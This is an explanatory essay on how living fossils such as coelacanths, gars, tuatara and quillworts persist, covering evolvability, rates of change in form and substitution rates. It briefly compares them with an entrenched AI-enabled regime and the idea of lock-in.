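# Robustness, evolvability and the persistence of living fossils, compared with an entrenched AI regime

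## What it means for a lineage to stay the same

A living fossil is a surviving animal or plant that looks much like relatives from very old rocks, though biologists use the term loosely and often dispute it. The most famous one was found on 22 December 1938, when Marjorie Courtenay-Latimer, curator of the East London Museum in South Africa, went to look through a trawler's catch and saw a blue fish about 1.5 metres long with fleshy, limb-like fins. She took it to the museum and sent a sketch to J. L. B. Smith, a fish expert at Rhodes University. Smith was away, and by the time he saw the specimen a taxidermist had mounted it and the soft parts were gone, but the scales, bones and fins were enough to identify it. According to the Linda Hall Library's *Marjorie Courtenay-Latimer* (2020), Smith announced in the journal *Nature* on 18 March 1939 that the fish was a coelacanth.

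Coelacanth fossils date from about 409 to 66 million years ago, according to the Natural History Museum's *Coelacanths*, and palaeontologists had assumed that the fish died out at about the same time as the dinosaurs. But coelacanths were still alive, and fishermen in the Comoro Islands, who called the fish *gombessa*, caught two or three a year. The discovery of living coelacanths led biologists to ask how a form can last so long when most forms change or vanish, a question that is still partly open.

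Writers on AI and power ask a similar question about regimes. *Stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that a lasting totalitarian state would have to eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. It adds that no past state came close to doing this, but that advanced AI and surveillance might make it possible.

The comparison needs a definite meaning for "staying the same", and biology has several.

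### Genes, bodies and lineages

Organisms inherit sequences of DNA, which cells copy when they divide. A mutation is a change in the sequence, often a copying error. An organism's genotype is its hereditary information, and its phenotype is the form and behaviour that develop from that information. Many genotypes can produce the same phenotype, and one genotype can produce different phenotypes in different conditions.

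Natural selection acts through phenotypes. When individuals differ in a heritable trait that affects how many offspring they leave, the variants that leave more become more common. Selection can push a trait in one direction, or keep it stable by removing departures from a middle value. In any finite population, a variant can also spread or disappear by chance.

Most new mutations soon vanish, but a few spread until every member of the population carries them. Biologists call each of these replacements a substitution. The substitution rate is the number of substitutions per site in the DNA per unit of time. For example, ten substitutions in a stretch of 1,000 sites over 10 million years is a rate of one per site per billion years. The rate measures change in the genotype only. Many substitutions have no visible effect, so a lineage can have a high rate while its body hardly changes.

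A lineage is a line of ancestors and descendants. It may be one species (roughly, populations whose members can interbreed) or a group of related species. A genus is a small group of related species. The living coelacanths belong to one genus, *Latimeria*, which has one species off eastern Africa and another off Indonesia.

### Robustness and evolvability

Robustness is the degree to which a phenotype stays the same when genes mutate or conditions vary. Two examples in Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, are the number of bristles on one part of a fruit fly's back and the five petals that flowers of the phlox family almost always have. The genes underlying a robust trait can keep mutating without visibly changing it.

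Evolvability is the capacity of a population or lineage to produce heritable variation that selection can use. Biologists use the word in two senses that are easily confused.

One sense concerns the variation a population has now. Over a few generations, a trait's response to selection depends on its additive genetic variance, V_A. This is the part of the variation among individuals that comes from the summed effects of separate gene variants, and so passes predictably from parents to offspring. Dividing it by the square of the trait's mean, μ, gives a measure that allows comparison between large traits and small ones:

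I_A = V_A / μ²

The result is the proportion by which the trait's average should shift in a generation if selection on the trait were as strong as selection on fitness itself. The median for traits of body form is 0.23 per cent in the estimates that Pélabon and colleagues collected. At that rate, compounded, a trait doubles in about 300 generations. Selection in nature is usually weaker than this and seldom favours the same direction for long. Still, a shortage of time does not explain why a lineage has kept its form for a hundred million years, unless its variation is very far below the median.

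The other sense concerns what development could produce, whether or not any living individual displays it. Almost all mammals, including giraffes, have seven neck vertebrae, while the number in birds varies widely. A mammal population can have plenty of heritable variation in neck length but almost no capacity to produce an eighth neck vertebra. Frietson Galis has suggested that mutations that change the number cause damage elsewhere in the body. A population can therefore be quite evolvable over the next fifty generations even if development tightly limits how it can change over the next fifty million years.

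Both senses matter for living fossils because a static form alone is little evidence of its cause. Horseshoe crabs have changed little in shape since the Jurassic. Selection may have kept their shape the same, or the variation needed to change it may rarely have arisen. Pélabon and colleagues regard the question as unresolved.

### Darwin's phrase and its later meanings

Charles Darwin used the phrase "living fossils" in a letter to the botanist Joseph Hooker on 24 December 1858, and again the next year in *On the Origin of Species*. *Revealing the rise of a living fossil menagerie* (Lidgard and Kitchen, 2023) reports that the phrase occurs only twice in the book's first edition. Darwin applied it to the platypus, the lungfish *Lepidosiren*, and the "ganoid" fishes, an old grouping of fish with armoured scales that included gars and sturgeons.

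Darwin's point about the platypus and *Lepidosiren* was about competition. He thought that species with large ranges and large numbers meet the most rivals, and that selection improves them further. Fresh water covers a smaller area, so old forms that had been outcompeted in the sea could survive there. "They have endured to the present day, from having inhabited a confined area," he wrote. He could hardly have added that the two animals look like their fossils, as a modern reader expects, because neither had a fossil record at the time, as Lidgard and Love observe. Elsewhere in the *Origin*, he does discuss unchanging shape in the shellfish-like *Lingula*, which he thought barely different from its Silurian relatives although most of its contemporaries had changed greatly.

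Later biologists kept both ideas and added more. Lidgard and Kitchen gathered 719 publications from 1860 to 2020 that call something a living fossil and give a reason, then scored the reasons. A case could have several reasons. The table gives the percentage of cases that rested on each criterion in the first and last of their three periods.

| Reason for the label | 1860–1950 | 1991–2020 |
|---|---|---|
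| Particular characters look ancestral | 18 | 33 |
| Long survival | 29 | 28 |
| Ancient or intermediate place in the family tree | 15 | 23 |
| General resemblance to an ancestral form | 35 | 19 |
| Few species now compared with the past | 22 | 16 |
| Small (relict) range now compared with the past | 16 | 15 |
| Slow rate of change | very few | 7 |
| Fossils found before living specimens | very few | 6 |

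Most people probably take "living fossil" to mean a lineage that has changed slowly, but authors in the latest period gave slow change as a reason for using the term in only 7 per cent of cases. They relied mostly on resemblance and age, which may suggest slow change but do not measure it.

The criteria can also give conflicting results for one animal. The tuatara, a lizard-like reptile of New Zealand, is the only survivor of a group that had spread almost worldwide by the Jurassic. According to Dresow's *Living fossils*, it now lives on thirty-two islands, so it easily meets the criteria for species count and range. Resemblance is harder to judge, because most of its extinct relatives are known from little more than jaws and teeth. A 2017 analysis found unusually slow change in form, but it had to rely on the lower jaw to compare enough species.

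Genetic studies of the tuatara have produced conflicting results. One team reported in 2008 that its mutation rate was 50 per cent higher than that of any other vertebrate then measured. A draft of the full genome in 2020 gave a rate 7 per cent lower than that of the slowest of the other reptiles in the comparison. Sterner (2023), in *Norms of evidence in the classification of living fossils*, attributes part of the disagreement to which traits and species the researchers sampled.

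### Parts and wholes

In *Rethinking Living Fossils*, the palaeontologist Scott Lidgard and the philosopher of science Alan Love propose that biologists keep the term "living fossil", which some critics would drop, but stop asking which species belong in the category. They would use the term to mark something that needs explaining, namely that certain characters have stayed stable for a very long time. They say that whether the coelacanth is a living fossil depends on why one is asking.

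Their proposal rests on distinguishing parts, such as a leaf, a shell or a gene, from wholes, which are the organism and its lineage. Biologists nearly always measure parts and draw conclusions about wholes. With fossils they have little choice, since hard parts survive far more often than soft ones. Some fossil *Ginkgo* leaves are indistinguishable from those on a living tree, but the genus may go back some 170 million years, and the date of its first appearance depends on which organ one looks for. The shield of a Jurassic horseshoe crab shares many characters with a modern one, but horseshoe crab lineages have moved out of the sea several times, changing in physiology and way of life.

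A single trait can be a poor guide to whether a whole lineage has stayed the same. In 2012, Melanie Hopkins and Lidgard tested which of three patterns best fitted each of 635 traits from 153 fossil species lineages: stasis, in which the trait's average fluctuates around a fixed value; a random walk, in which the average wanders and can end up far from where it started; or a steady trend. Sterner reports that about 54 per cent of the traits fitted a random walk, 42 per cent stasis and 6 per cent a trend, and that most species showed a mixture. A palaeontologist who judged each lineage by one randomly chosen trait would have called roughly two in five static, and many of those would have had other traits that were changing.

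The philosopher Derek Turner would restrict the term "living fossil" to groups that combine three features: a form stable since deep prehistory, few living species, and a large contribution to the diversity of the evolutionary tree. This definition suits conservation, where the aim is to decide what to save. Lidgard and Love reply that it is unclear why these three criteria should outrank the others biologists use, and that Turner's definition fits within their broader programme anyway.

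Sterner raises a more serious worry, that researchers who share a topic but no standard of evidence may dispute classifications indefinitely. His example is crocodiles, whose skulls look highly conserved in flat profile, apart from the length of the snout. In 2021, Ryan Felice and colleagues used three-dimensional scans and found that the snout's cross-section also differed between aquatic fish-eaters and land-dwelling species. They concluded that modern crocodiles evolve quickly within a narrow range of shapes. Even the standard model of stasis allows fast change without net change, because a trait can fluctuate widely around a fixed average. "Slow" and "no net change" are therefore separate claims.

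In a later editorial, *New perspectives on living fossils*, Lidgard and Love (2023) ask anyone who uses the term to state the criterion, characters and comparison they have in mind. This rules out the most common mistake, inferring a conserved lineage from one conserved organ, but it does not settle which traits a researcher ought to sample, so Sterner's complaint partly stands.

Rosindell, Manson and colleagues (2023), in *Phylogenetic Biodiversity Metrics Should Account for Both Accumulation and Attrition*, try to put a number on what a species has kept. They suppose that lineages lose inherited features at a constant rate ρ, so that after a time L the fraction left is

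R = e^(−ρL)

If a lineage lost 1 per cent of its remaining original features every million years, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would keep 37 per cent of them after 100 million years and about 2 per cent after 400 million. On this approach, living fossils are the species that preserve the rarest ancestral features, those that few other surviving species still have. The constant rate is a simplification, since selection may strongly preserve one feature and let another disappear. But it gives a baseline in which some loss is expected, and the retention of many old features over a very long time needs explaining.

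### A lasting form and a surviving lineage

A form persists when a stated set of characters lasts, whichever species carry it. The coelacanth body plan, for example, has lasted 400 million years through a succession of species, though how closely the living fish matches the old ones is disputed. No single species is known to have lasted that long. *The first late cretaceous mawsoniid coelacanth* (Cavin, Toriño and colleagues, 2021) notes that the living genus, *Latimeria*, has no fossil record, and the ancient coelacanths belong to other genera. A lineage can also keep its form while it diversifies. Tadpole shrimps, small freshwater crustaceans, have kept much the same shape since the Devonian, but *Multiple global radiations in tadpole shrimps challenge the concept of 'living fossils'* (Mathers, Hammond and colleagues, 2013) describes repeated bursts of diversification in the group, which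 includes many species that look alike but differ genetically.

A lineage can also survive by changing, as the ancestors of land vertebrates did. They were lobe-finned fishes, the group that includes coelacanths, so the lineage leading to frogs and humans is exactly as old as the coelacanth's.

A lineage survives unchanged only if it continues and the characters in question stay the same. Almost certainly, no lineage has kept every gene and organ the same over geological time. A claim that a lineage has survived unchanged is testable only with a list of the characters it covers.

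Similarly, a ruling party can keep its name and flag for a century while its aims drift, or hold on to power by trading its old aims for new ones. Lock-in means that some feature of the world will very probably last for a very long time. The regime that worries writers on lock-in is one that keeps both its power and its goals.

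## How little coelacanths and other living fossils have changed in form

The coelacanth fossil record runs from the Early Devonian, some 410 million years ago, to the end of the Cretaceous, but it is patchy. Clement, Cloutier and colleagues (2024), in *A Late Devonian coelacanth reconfigures actinistian phylogeny, disparity, and evolutionary dynamics*, count about 175 fossil species, and Cavin, Piuz and colleagues (2021), in *Giant Mesozoic coelacanths (Osteichthyes, Actinistia) reveal high body size disparity*, give a total of about 63 genera. Nobody has found a coelacanth fossil from the Cenozoic, the era that began when the dinosaurs died out, which leaves a gap of 66 million years between the last fossils and the living fish. The early record is also poor, with only 20 or so Devonian species, about half of them too incomplete to describe formally. The oldest remains are mostly single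 bones.

Most coelacanths are easy to recognise by their fleshy fins, their three-lobed tail, a sense organ that opens through pores in the snout, and a joint across the skull roof between its front and back halves. *Why Coelacanths Are Almost “Living Fossils”?* (Cavin and Alvarez, 2022) reports that the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley noticed how little they varied as early as 1866. The idea of an unchanging coelacanth is therefore older than the discovery of a living one, which came 72 years later, when Courtenay-Latimer saw her blue fish.

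### Measuring change in form

Palaeontologists measure change by breaking the skeleton down into characters. A discrete character has a few possible states, such as a bone being present or absent. Other characters are counts, such as the number of rays in a fin, or continuous measurements, such as the ratio of the lengths of two skull bones. Clement and colleagues scored 82 coelacanth species for 268 discrete characters, 14 counts and 40 continuous characters.

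They then built a family tree with dates on it. Their method assigns probabilities to possible trees, dates and rates of change, given the characters and the ages of the fossils. The rate on a branch is the amount of change along it divided by the time it lasted, so an error in the dates becomes an error in the rate. For a continuous character x, the model assumes a random walk, in which the expected squared change after a time t is

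E[(x_t − x_0)²] = σ²t

and σ² is the rate. A proportion that wanders for four times as long typically ends up only twice as far from where it started.

Disparity is the variety of form among the species of one period. Researchers usually measure it by plotting each species as a point, with similar species close together, and seeing how much space the points cover. A group can evolve quickly and still have low disparity if its species keep changing within a small area of the plot, as modern crocodile skulls seem to have done.

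### The dispute over the coelacanth's body

Casane and Laurenti (2013) argued in *Why coelacanths are not ‘living fossils’* that the fossils do not support the idea that the coelacanth body has stayed the same. Some extinct coelacanths were short and round, others long and slender. *Holopterygius* looked like an eel and *Allenypterus* rather like a piranha. The number and spacing of the vertebrae also varied a good deal, which suggests that these fish swam in different ways.

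Casane and Laurenti's most telling comparison is between *Latimeria*, the living coelacanth, and *Macropoma*, a Cretaceous genus that they treat as its closest known relative. *Macropoma* was about half a metre long, a third of the length of *Latimeria*. Its swim bladder had a bony wall, whereas *Latimeria*'s is full of oil, and it probably lived in a different environment. Its mouth opened forward under a bulging snout, while *Latimeria*'s opens upward. Even the coelacanth's famous fins have changed, from a strongly lopsided skeleton in the Devonian *Shoshonia* to a nearly symmetrical one in *Latimeria*.

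They also take the lack of any fossil *Latimeria* as a sign that the differences are large. This is weaker evidence, because the boundaries of a genus are a matter of judgement. The same problem weakens an argument on the other side, that some coelacanth genera lasted a long time. Cavin and Alvarez point to *Mawsonia*, a giant coelacanth that lasted 50 to 80 million years with almost no change in form, and *The first Jurassic coelacanth from Switzerland* describes a fossil that extends the range of another genus, *Libys*, by about 34 million years. A genus lasts as long as palaeontologists keep assigning similar fossils to it, so its lifespan partly reflects how they classify fossils.

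Cavin and Guinot (2014), in *Coelacanths as "almost living fossils"*, accepted the differences that Casane and Laurenti listed, but asked whether coelacanths had changed as fast as other vertebrates. They traced three lines of descent over roughly the same 400 million years, leading to *Latimeria*, the perch and a hummingbird, and matched the fossil genera along each line by age. They then searched published data for features that had arisen only once and counted how many appeared along each line. Because the evolutionary trees differed most at the base, they repeated the count without the earliest branching point.

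| Line leading to | New features in 400 million years | Per million years | New features without the earliest branching point (360 million years) | Per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coelacanth (two data sets) | 20 or 21 | 0.05 | 13 or 15 | 0.04 |
| Perch | 57 | 0.14 | 51 | 0.14 |
| Hummingbird | 127 | 0.32 | 98 | 0.27 |

By these figures, the perch's line gained new features about three times as fast as the coelacanth's, and the hummingbird's about six times as fast. Changes in the coelacanth's line mostly affected details of bones, such as a small projection or a fusion, while in the hummingbird's line the whole skeleton changed as its ancestors moved onto land and later began to fly.

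The exact ratios are unreliable because the counts come from different lists of characters, and a longer list will usually include more new features. Cavin and Guinot think this makes the contrast look smaller than it was, since no single list covered the whole of the perch or hummingbird line. They also concede that a giant salamander and a bichir, an African fish, would probably have shown fewer changes than the hummingbird and the perch. So the comparison shows that the coelacanth line avoided the large transformations that some other vertebrates went through, but not that coelacanths changed more slowly than every other vertebrate.

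The two sides were also partly measuring different things. Casane and Laurenti described the variety of the whole group, including side branches that died out. Cavin and Guinot followed the one line that leads to *Latimeria*, and so left out unusual forms such as *Allenypterus*.

### Old structures, new proportions

Clement and colleagues' analysis partly reconciles the two positions, because it gives separate rates for the three kinds of character. All three kinds evolved fastest in the Devonian and then slowed, with a few exceptions. After the Cretaceous, discrete characters almost stopped changing, and *Latimeria* has accumulated no more change in them than its Cretaceous relatives had. Counts and proportions, however, kept changing at rates typical of the Mesozoic, the era of the dinosaurs.

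The same split explains the odd-looking species. *Holopterygius* and *Allenypterus* have high rates of change in counts and proportions but ordinary rates in discrete characters, so they were strangely shaped but had the usual coelacanth parts.

How much coelacanths have changed in form also depends on the region of the body. *Latimeria* is close to its Mesozoic relatives in discrete characters and cheek shape, but well away from them in body outline and lower jaw shape. Across coelacanths as a whole, the cheek varied most, becoming narrower after the Devonian and deeper between the Triassic and the Jurassic. The shape comparisons use only 34 to 38 species each. The plot of discrete characters includes all 82, but its two axes capture only about 53 per cent of the variation, so species close together on it may still differ in other ways.

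Clement and colleagues conclude that their rates support the label "living fossil", with qualifications. In *New fossil fish on plate tectonics map*, Flinders University's press release about the same paper, co-author Richard Cloutier said that *Latimeria* is still evolving and might not deserve the label. Both statements fit the data, because the fish looks static when judged by new structures but not when judged by proportions.

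New fossils have changed palaeontologists' view of Devonian coelacanths. Clement and colleagues' paper describes *Ngamugawi wirngarri*, a coelacanth that lived in Western Australia some 383 million years ago and had a skull about two centimetres long. Its skull proportions fall between those of the most primitive coelacanths and those of the "anatomically modern" ones. Palaeontologists had seen a wide gap between these two groups, but now only one species stands clearly apart from the rest.

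To find out why the rate varied, Clement and colleagues compared each species' rate with five measures of the ancient environment: tectonic plate activity, the area of flooded continent, sea temperature, carbon dioxide and oxygen. They used boosted regression trees, a statistical method that adds together many small decision rules and calculates how much each variable contributed to the predictions. Over 1,000 runs on resampled data, the median contribution was 36 per cent for plate activity and 24 per cent for flooded area. Rates were higher when the plates were more active, perhaps because moving continents created new habitats and separated populations.

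This is only a suggestive correlation. The shares in a run add up to 100 per cent, so five equally useful variables would get 20 per cent each. The share for plate activity ranges from 13 to 60 per cent, which overlaps heavily with the range of 2 to 46 per cent for flooded area.

Cavin and Alvarez propose slow breeding as another possible explanation. Growth lines on the scales of *Latimeria* suggest that it lives for about a century, matures at around 50 and carries its young for five years. A generation therefore takes at least 54 years, about twelve times the average for a sample of ray-finned fishes. Extinct giants such as *Mawsonia*, which grew to more than five metres, may have matured even later, though Cavin and Alvarez call this partly speculative. Long generations could well slow evolution but could hardly stop it, since 66 million years allows about 1.2 million generations of 54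 years, far more than strong selection needs to reshape a trait.

### A Triassic burst and a Cenozoic gap

Coelacanths once changed a great deal in a short time. *Early Mesozoic burst of morphological disparity in the slow-evolving coelacanth fish lineage* (Ferrante and Cavin, 2023) describes a small group of species that lived between 242 and 241 million years ago in lagoons and shallow basins in what is now the Alps. Two of the genera, *Foreyia* and *Rieppelia*, were plump fish with enlarged heads and very short backbones. In *Rieppelia*, the head, trunk and tail fin each took up a third of the body's length, and the gill cover was larger than the whole cheek. In both genera, the two halves of the skull roof had fused, closing the joint that other coelacanths kept. *Foreyia* had fewer pectoral fin rays than its relatives, and *Rieppelia* had more.

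The burst came about ten million years after the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, while marine life was still recovering, and Ferrante and Cavin suggest that isolated basins offered room for specialists. They also suggest that changes in when and where the hedgehog genes were active could account for most of the odd features together, because these genes help to control the growth of skull bones, gill covers and fin rays in living vertebrates. Nobody can test this on the extinct fish, and they offer it only as a model. An earlier study of *Foreyia* by Cavin, Mennecart and colleagues (2017), *Heterochronic evolution explains novel body shape in a Triassic coelacanth from Switzerland*, proposed the *Pax1/9* genes instead. Whichever genes were involved, coelacanth development could evidently still produce a very different body 170 million years after the group first appeared, though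 it is not known why it did so on this scale only once.

Ferrante and Cavin (2025), in *A deep dive into the coelacanth phylogeny*, warn that the apparent halt after the Cretaceous may partly reflect missing fossils. If a bone disappeared early in the Cenozoic and later returned, the living fish would match its Cretaceous relatives and the analysis would show no change. The analysis would also miss a cluster of strange species that arose and died out within the Cenozoic. The Triassic cluster lasted only about a million years, and it would be unknown without a few fossil-rich sites in and around Switzerland.

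Despite the gap in the fossil record, the net difference between *Latimeria* and the Cretaceous fossils can still be measured, and in discrete characters it is small. The missing fossils also affect all three kinds of character, yet counts and proportions show no slowdown. It is therefore fairly certain that the structures of the coelacanth skeleton have changed little on balance since the Cretaceous. Without Cenozoic fossils, nobody can tell whether they stayed the same throughout or varied and then returned to their earlier form.

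In their 2025 study, Ferrante and Cavin also checked the data. They revised the list of characters that researchers had been using since the 1990s, ending up with 112, and corrected 171 scoring mistakes affecting 37 kinds of coelacanth. The family tree came out much as before, although most of its branches were weakly supported. Clement and colleagues put *Styloichthys*, a Devonian fish from China, at the base of the coelacanth tree, but Ferrante and Cavin leave it out because it has an upper jaw bone that coelacanths lost and lacks a shoulder bone that coelacanths share. If Ferrante and Cavin are right, some of the rapid early change in Clement and colleagues' tree may not have happened in coelacanths.

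### Four other living fossils

The evidence for an unchanged form is stronger for tadpole shrimps than for coelacanths. Mathers and colleagues report that living members of the genus *Triops* are indistinguishable from Triassic fossils, and living *Lepidurus* from Jurassic ones. The living species are much younger than those fossils. They estimate, from the DNA of 38 species and the dates of related crustacean fossils, that the two genera separated about 184 million years ago and that new species began to form faster about 73 million years ago. Because so many species look alike, a Triassic fossil that matches a living shrimp is not necessarily its ancestor.

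*Isoetes*, the quillworts, are small water plants with a tuft of stiff leaves on a woody base. In *Phylogenomics indicates the “living fossil” Isoetes diversified in the Cenozoic*, Wood, Besnard and colleagues (2020) judge that the plants' overall form has hardly changed since at least the Jurassic. Earlier studies placed the common ancestor of the living species 147 to 251 million years ago. Wood and colleagues' best estimate for that ancestor is only 45 to 60 million years ago, with a 95 per cent range of 16 to 86 million.

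The range is wide because the nearest fossils that can set the clock come from distant relatives of the quillworts. The estimated age also depends on which DNA is used. Genes from the chloroplast, the part of the cell that carries out photosynthesis, gave an age of only 23 to 24 million years. But chloroplast DNA had changed about 4.5 times as much in the quillworts' closest living relatives as in the quillworts, which makes it a bad clock. The ratio was about 1.25 for DNA from the cell nucleus, so Wood and colleagues preferred nuclear DNA.

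A form can be old even when the species that have it are young, and those young species arguably strengthen the evidence for stasis. More than 200 species of quillwort live around the world in habitats from temporary pools to nutrient-poor lakes, and they differ mainly in small features such as their spores and the number of lobes on the base. Each species had some opportunity to depart from the common form. The single surviving genus of coelacanth offers far fewer such opportunities. However, the quillworts are not fully independent tests of stasis, because they all inherited the same way of developing. Mathers and colleagues raise the same difficulty for tadpole shrimps when they ask whether unchanging selection or limits in development kept the form in place.

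The evidence on crocodilians is mixed. Their modern body plan is about 200 million years old, and all 24 living species are amphibious ambush predators. Stockdale and Benton (2021), in *Environmental drivers of body size evolution in crocodile-line archosaurs*, studied body size in crocodilians and their extinct relatives, which included sea-going species and large armoured plant-eaters. Body size changed most slowly in the Early Cretaceous. The rate of change rose sharply in the Eocene, which began about 56 million years ago, and stayed high. Yet living species vary relatively little in size.

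Stockdale and Benton also tested whether body size had stayed near an optimum, as it would under long-lasting stabilizing selection. That model did no better than a random walk. An earlier study had favoured it, but used skull length as a proxy for body size. Stockdale and Benton object that long-snouted and short-snouted animals with skulls of equal length can differ twofold in body length. They conclude that crocodiles are not living fossils. That seems right for body size, but size is only one trait, and it can change a great deal without altering an animal's basic build.

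The tuatara's group has about 60 known species and a history of at least 230 million years. Casane and Laurenti cite a 2012 study by Meloro and Jones, who found enough variety in the teeth and skulls of the tuatara's fossil relatives to dispute the label "living fossil". Simões, Caldwell and Pierce (2020), in *Sphenodontian phylogeny and the impact of model choice*, scored 131 characters from the whole skeleton, because earlier studies of the skull and of the lower jaw had conflicted. They found that change in the skull, the jaws and teeth, and the rest of the skeleton slowed gradually throughout the group's history.

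This supports a slowdown, though its size is uncertain. Simões and colleagues show that the estimated date of the tree's root shifts by 23 to 40 million years depending on whether any of the fossils are assumed to be possible direct ancestors of others, and the rates depend on those dates. The group's fossils also become much scarcer after the Jurassic, so the warning about coelacanths applies here too. We can't infer much about the tuatara's relatives from slow change in the line leading to it, since most of them are extinct and some looked quite different.

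### Which claims of stasis hold

The case for little change is strongest for the overall build of tadpole shrimps and quillworts, which has lasted some 200 million years as far as fossils can show. Crocodilians have kept a body plan for about as long, but their body size has changed. Coelacanths changed quickly in the Devonian, and their fins, jaws, body outline and size all changed later, so the popular claim that they have gone 400 million years without change is wrong. However, the line leading to *Latimeria* has gained few new structures in the past 360 million years, and hardly any since the Cretaceous. The tuatara's skeleton probably changed more and more slowly, but the group it belongs to was varied.

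None of the five has stopped evolving, and a good explanation has to allow for that. If coelacanths had run out of heritable variation, their proportions should have stopped changing along with their structures, but their proportions kept changing.

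## Slow genetic change and accurate copying in gars and other living fossils

The simplest explanation for an unchanging body is unchanging DNA. If a lineage's cells make few lasting errors in their DNA, new variants are rare and selection has little to act on. The best evidence for this idea comes from gars, long-snouted freshwater fish that Darwin counted among his living fossils. Late Jurassic gars look almost the same as living ones.

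Brownstein, MacGuigan and colleagues (2024), in *The genomic signatures of evolutionary stasis*, propose a chain of causes. Gars acquire few mutations, so they accumulate few substitutions. Separated populations can therefore still interbreed after much longer apart, new species seldom form, and gars' bodies change little. The evidence for some of these links is much stronger than for others.

### From copying errors to new species

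*A comparison of humans and baboons* explains that mutations start either as copying errors or as damage that a cell fails to repair before it next copies its DNA. Only mutations in the germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, reach the next generation.

Suppose that μ new mutations arise per site per generation. A population of N individuals carries 2N copies of each site, so it produces 2Nμ new mutations per site. A neutral mutation, one that makes no difference to survival or reproduction, begins as a single copy among 2N and has a chance of 1/(2N) of eventually replacing all the others. The neutral substitution rate per generation is therefore

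k = 2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ

Dividing the per-generation rate μ by the generation time g, in years, gives a yearly rate of μ/g. A lineage can therefore evolve slowly at neutral sites because few mutations arise per generation or because its generations are long. At sites that matter to the organism, selection can slow change further by removing harmful mutations.

The next link concerns hybrids. When two populations separate, each accumulates substitutions that work well with its own genes but have never occurred alongside the other's. Some pairs will clash when they meet in a hybrid. If K substitutions separate the populations, there are about K²/2 pairs, and if each pair has a small probability p of clashing, the expected number of clashes is

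I ≈ pK²/2

The snowball model is named for the way genetic incompatibilities between two populations build up faster as substitutions accumulate. The number of incompatibilities grows roughly with the square of the number of substitutions, so two populations with a tenth of the usual substitution rate should have only about a hundredth as many incompatibilities after the same time.

### Rates in 478 vertebrates

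Brownstein and colleagues estimated substitution rates for 1,105 exons, stretches of DNA that code for parts of proteins, in 478 species of jawed vertebrates. They used published family trees, kept the dates fixed, and calculated a rate for each exon in each major group. The table gives some of the mean rates in substitutions per site, apparently per million years, since the trees are dated in millions of years. Teleosts are the group that includes most living fish.

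| Group | Species sampled | Mean rate | Multiple of the gar rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gars | 7 | 0.000087 | 1 |
| Sturgeons and paddlefish | 3 | 0.00019 | 2 |
| Turtles | 22 | 0.0033 | 38 |
| Crocodilians | 4 | 0.0039 | 45 |
| Sharks and their relatives | 5 | 0.0058 | 66 |
| Teleosts, reduced sample | 7 | 0.0072 | 83 |
| Placental mammals | 42 | 0.020 | 232 |
| Birds | 60 | 0.021 | 242 |
| Teleosts, full sample | 292 | 0.063 | 728 |

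The two rows for teleosts show how much the estimated rate depends on sample size. When Brownstein and colleagues cut the sample from 292 species to seven, to match the number of gars, the teleost rate fell about ninefold. The rate for lizards and their relatives halved when they did the same. Part of the contrast between large and small groups must therefore come from the sampling. The comparison with seven teleosts is fairer, and it still puts the teleost rate at about 80 times the gar rate.

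Even that may be too large. Among the seven teleosts, the standard deviation across exons is more than twice the mean, so a few very fast exons probably pull the mean up. The absolute rates also look doubtful. *De Novo Mutation Rates in Sticklebacks* compared parents with their offspring and found 4.56 mutations per billion sites per generation. If a stickleback generation lasted one year, that would be about 0.0046 per site per million years, or one fourteenth of the rate for the full teleost sample. The higher figure is hard to believe because neutral substitutions cannot accumulate faster than mutations occur, though sticklebacks are only one kind of teleost.

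The evidence that gar DNA changes slowly is much firmer than the evidence for how slowly it changes. In both gars and sturgeons, sister species that separated more than 20 million years ago have identical sequences in many exons. Brownstein, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic Distortion of Jawed Vertebrate Phylogeny*, also dated the living gars and the living sturgeons and paddlefish without the fossils that set their minimum ages. Because the DNA of these fish has changed so little, the analysis placed the groups' common ancestors only 9 to 23 million years ago, although the oldest complete skeletons from the living gar group are about 97 million years old.

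### Few mutations or strong selection

Gar exons could evolve slowly because selection removes nearly every change to gar proteins. To check this, Brownstein and colleagues looked at fourfold degenerate sites. Cells read protein-coding DNA in groups of three letters, and each group specifies an amino acid, a building block of proteins. At a fourfold degenerate site, usually the third letter of a group, all four possible letters specify the same amino acid, so a mutation there doesn't change the protein. Selection should therefore have little effect on it, and the substitution rate should be close to the mutation rate.

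Gars changed more slowly at these sites than every other group tested except crocodilians. Selection on proteins alone would have left them with ordinary rates there, so this is good evidence that gars acquire few mutations per year. One problem is that in every group except gars, fourfold sites changed more slowly than exons as a whole, the opposite of what one would expect. Brownstein and colleagues suggest that selection may favour some three-letter groups over others with the same meaning, and they also calculated the two kinds of rate differently. Another problem is that the paper's abstract extends the result to sturgeons, although the researchers left sturgeons out of this test because they could not find matching sequences for all three species.

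Brownstein and colleagues speculate that gars may have few mutations per year because they repair DNA unusually efficiently. They cite earlier work suggesting that sturgeons repair DNA very effectively, perhaps because of differences in the activity of a repair gene called *xpc*. *Stable genome structures in living fossil fishes* (2026) adds that 91 genes for DNA repair and genome stability on the gars' small chromosomes show signs of positive selection. That makes the idea more plausible but does not show that gars repair DNA better than other fish. In their 2026 study, Brownstein and colleagues still describe the mechanism as unclear.

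### Long generations as a rival cause

Long generations would also produce few mutations per year. Bergeron and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of the germline mutation rate across vertebrates*, sequenced 151 sets of two parents and one offspring from 68 species. The mutation rate per generation varied 40-fold, and the main life-history traits associated with the differences were generation time, age at maturity and fecundity. A 2026 review, *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, included only species with at least five such families and found a roughly tenfold range in the rate per generation, although generation times varied about a thousandfold. The review's preprint reports that the yearly rate in mammals falls as generations lengthen.

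By this reasoning, coelacanth genes should change slowly even if coelacanths copy DNA no more accurately than other fish. Their generations are about twelve times as long as those of an average ray-finned fish, so the same number of mutations per generation would give them a twelfth of the yearly mutation rate. The difference may be smaller, because a long-lived animal's germline cells usually divide more often before it breeds. Cavin and Alvarez cite human males, whose germline goes through about 401 cell generations, compared with 62 in male mice.

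Sturgeons also mature late, usually not before the age of ten (Du, Stöck and colleagues, 2020, *The sterlet sturgeon genome sequence and the mechanisms of segmental rediploidization*). Brownstein and colleagues measured change per unit of time rather than per generation, so their results cannot show how much of the slow change comes from better repair and how much from later breeding. Generations ten times as long would explain roughly a tenfold gap but not an 80-fold one, if the gap really is that large.

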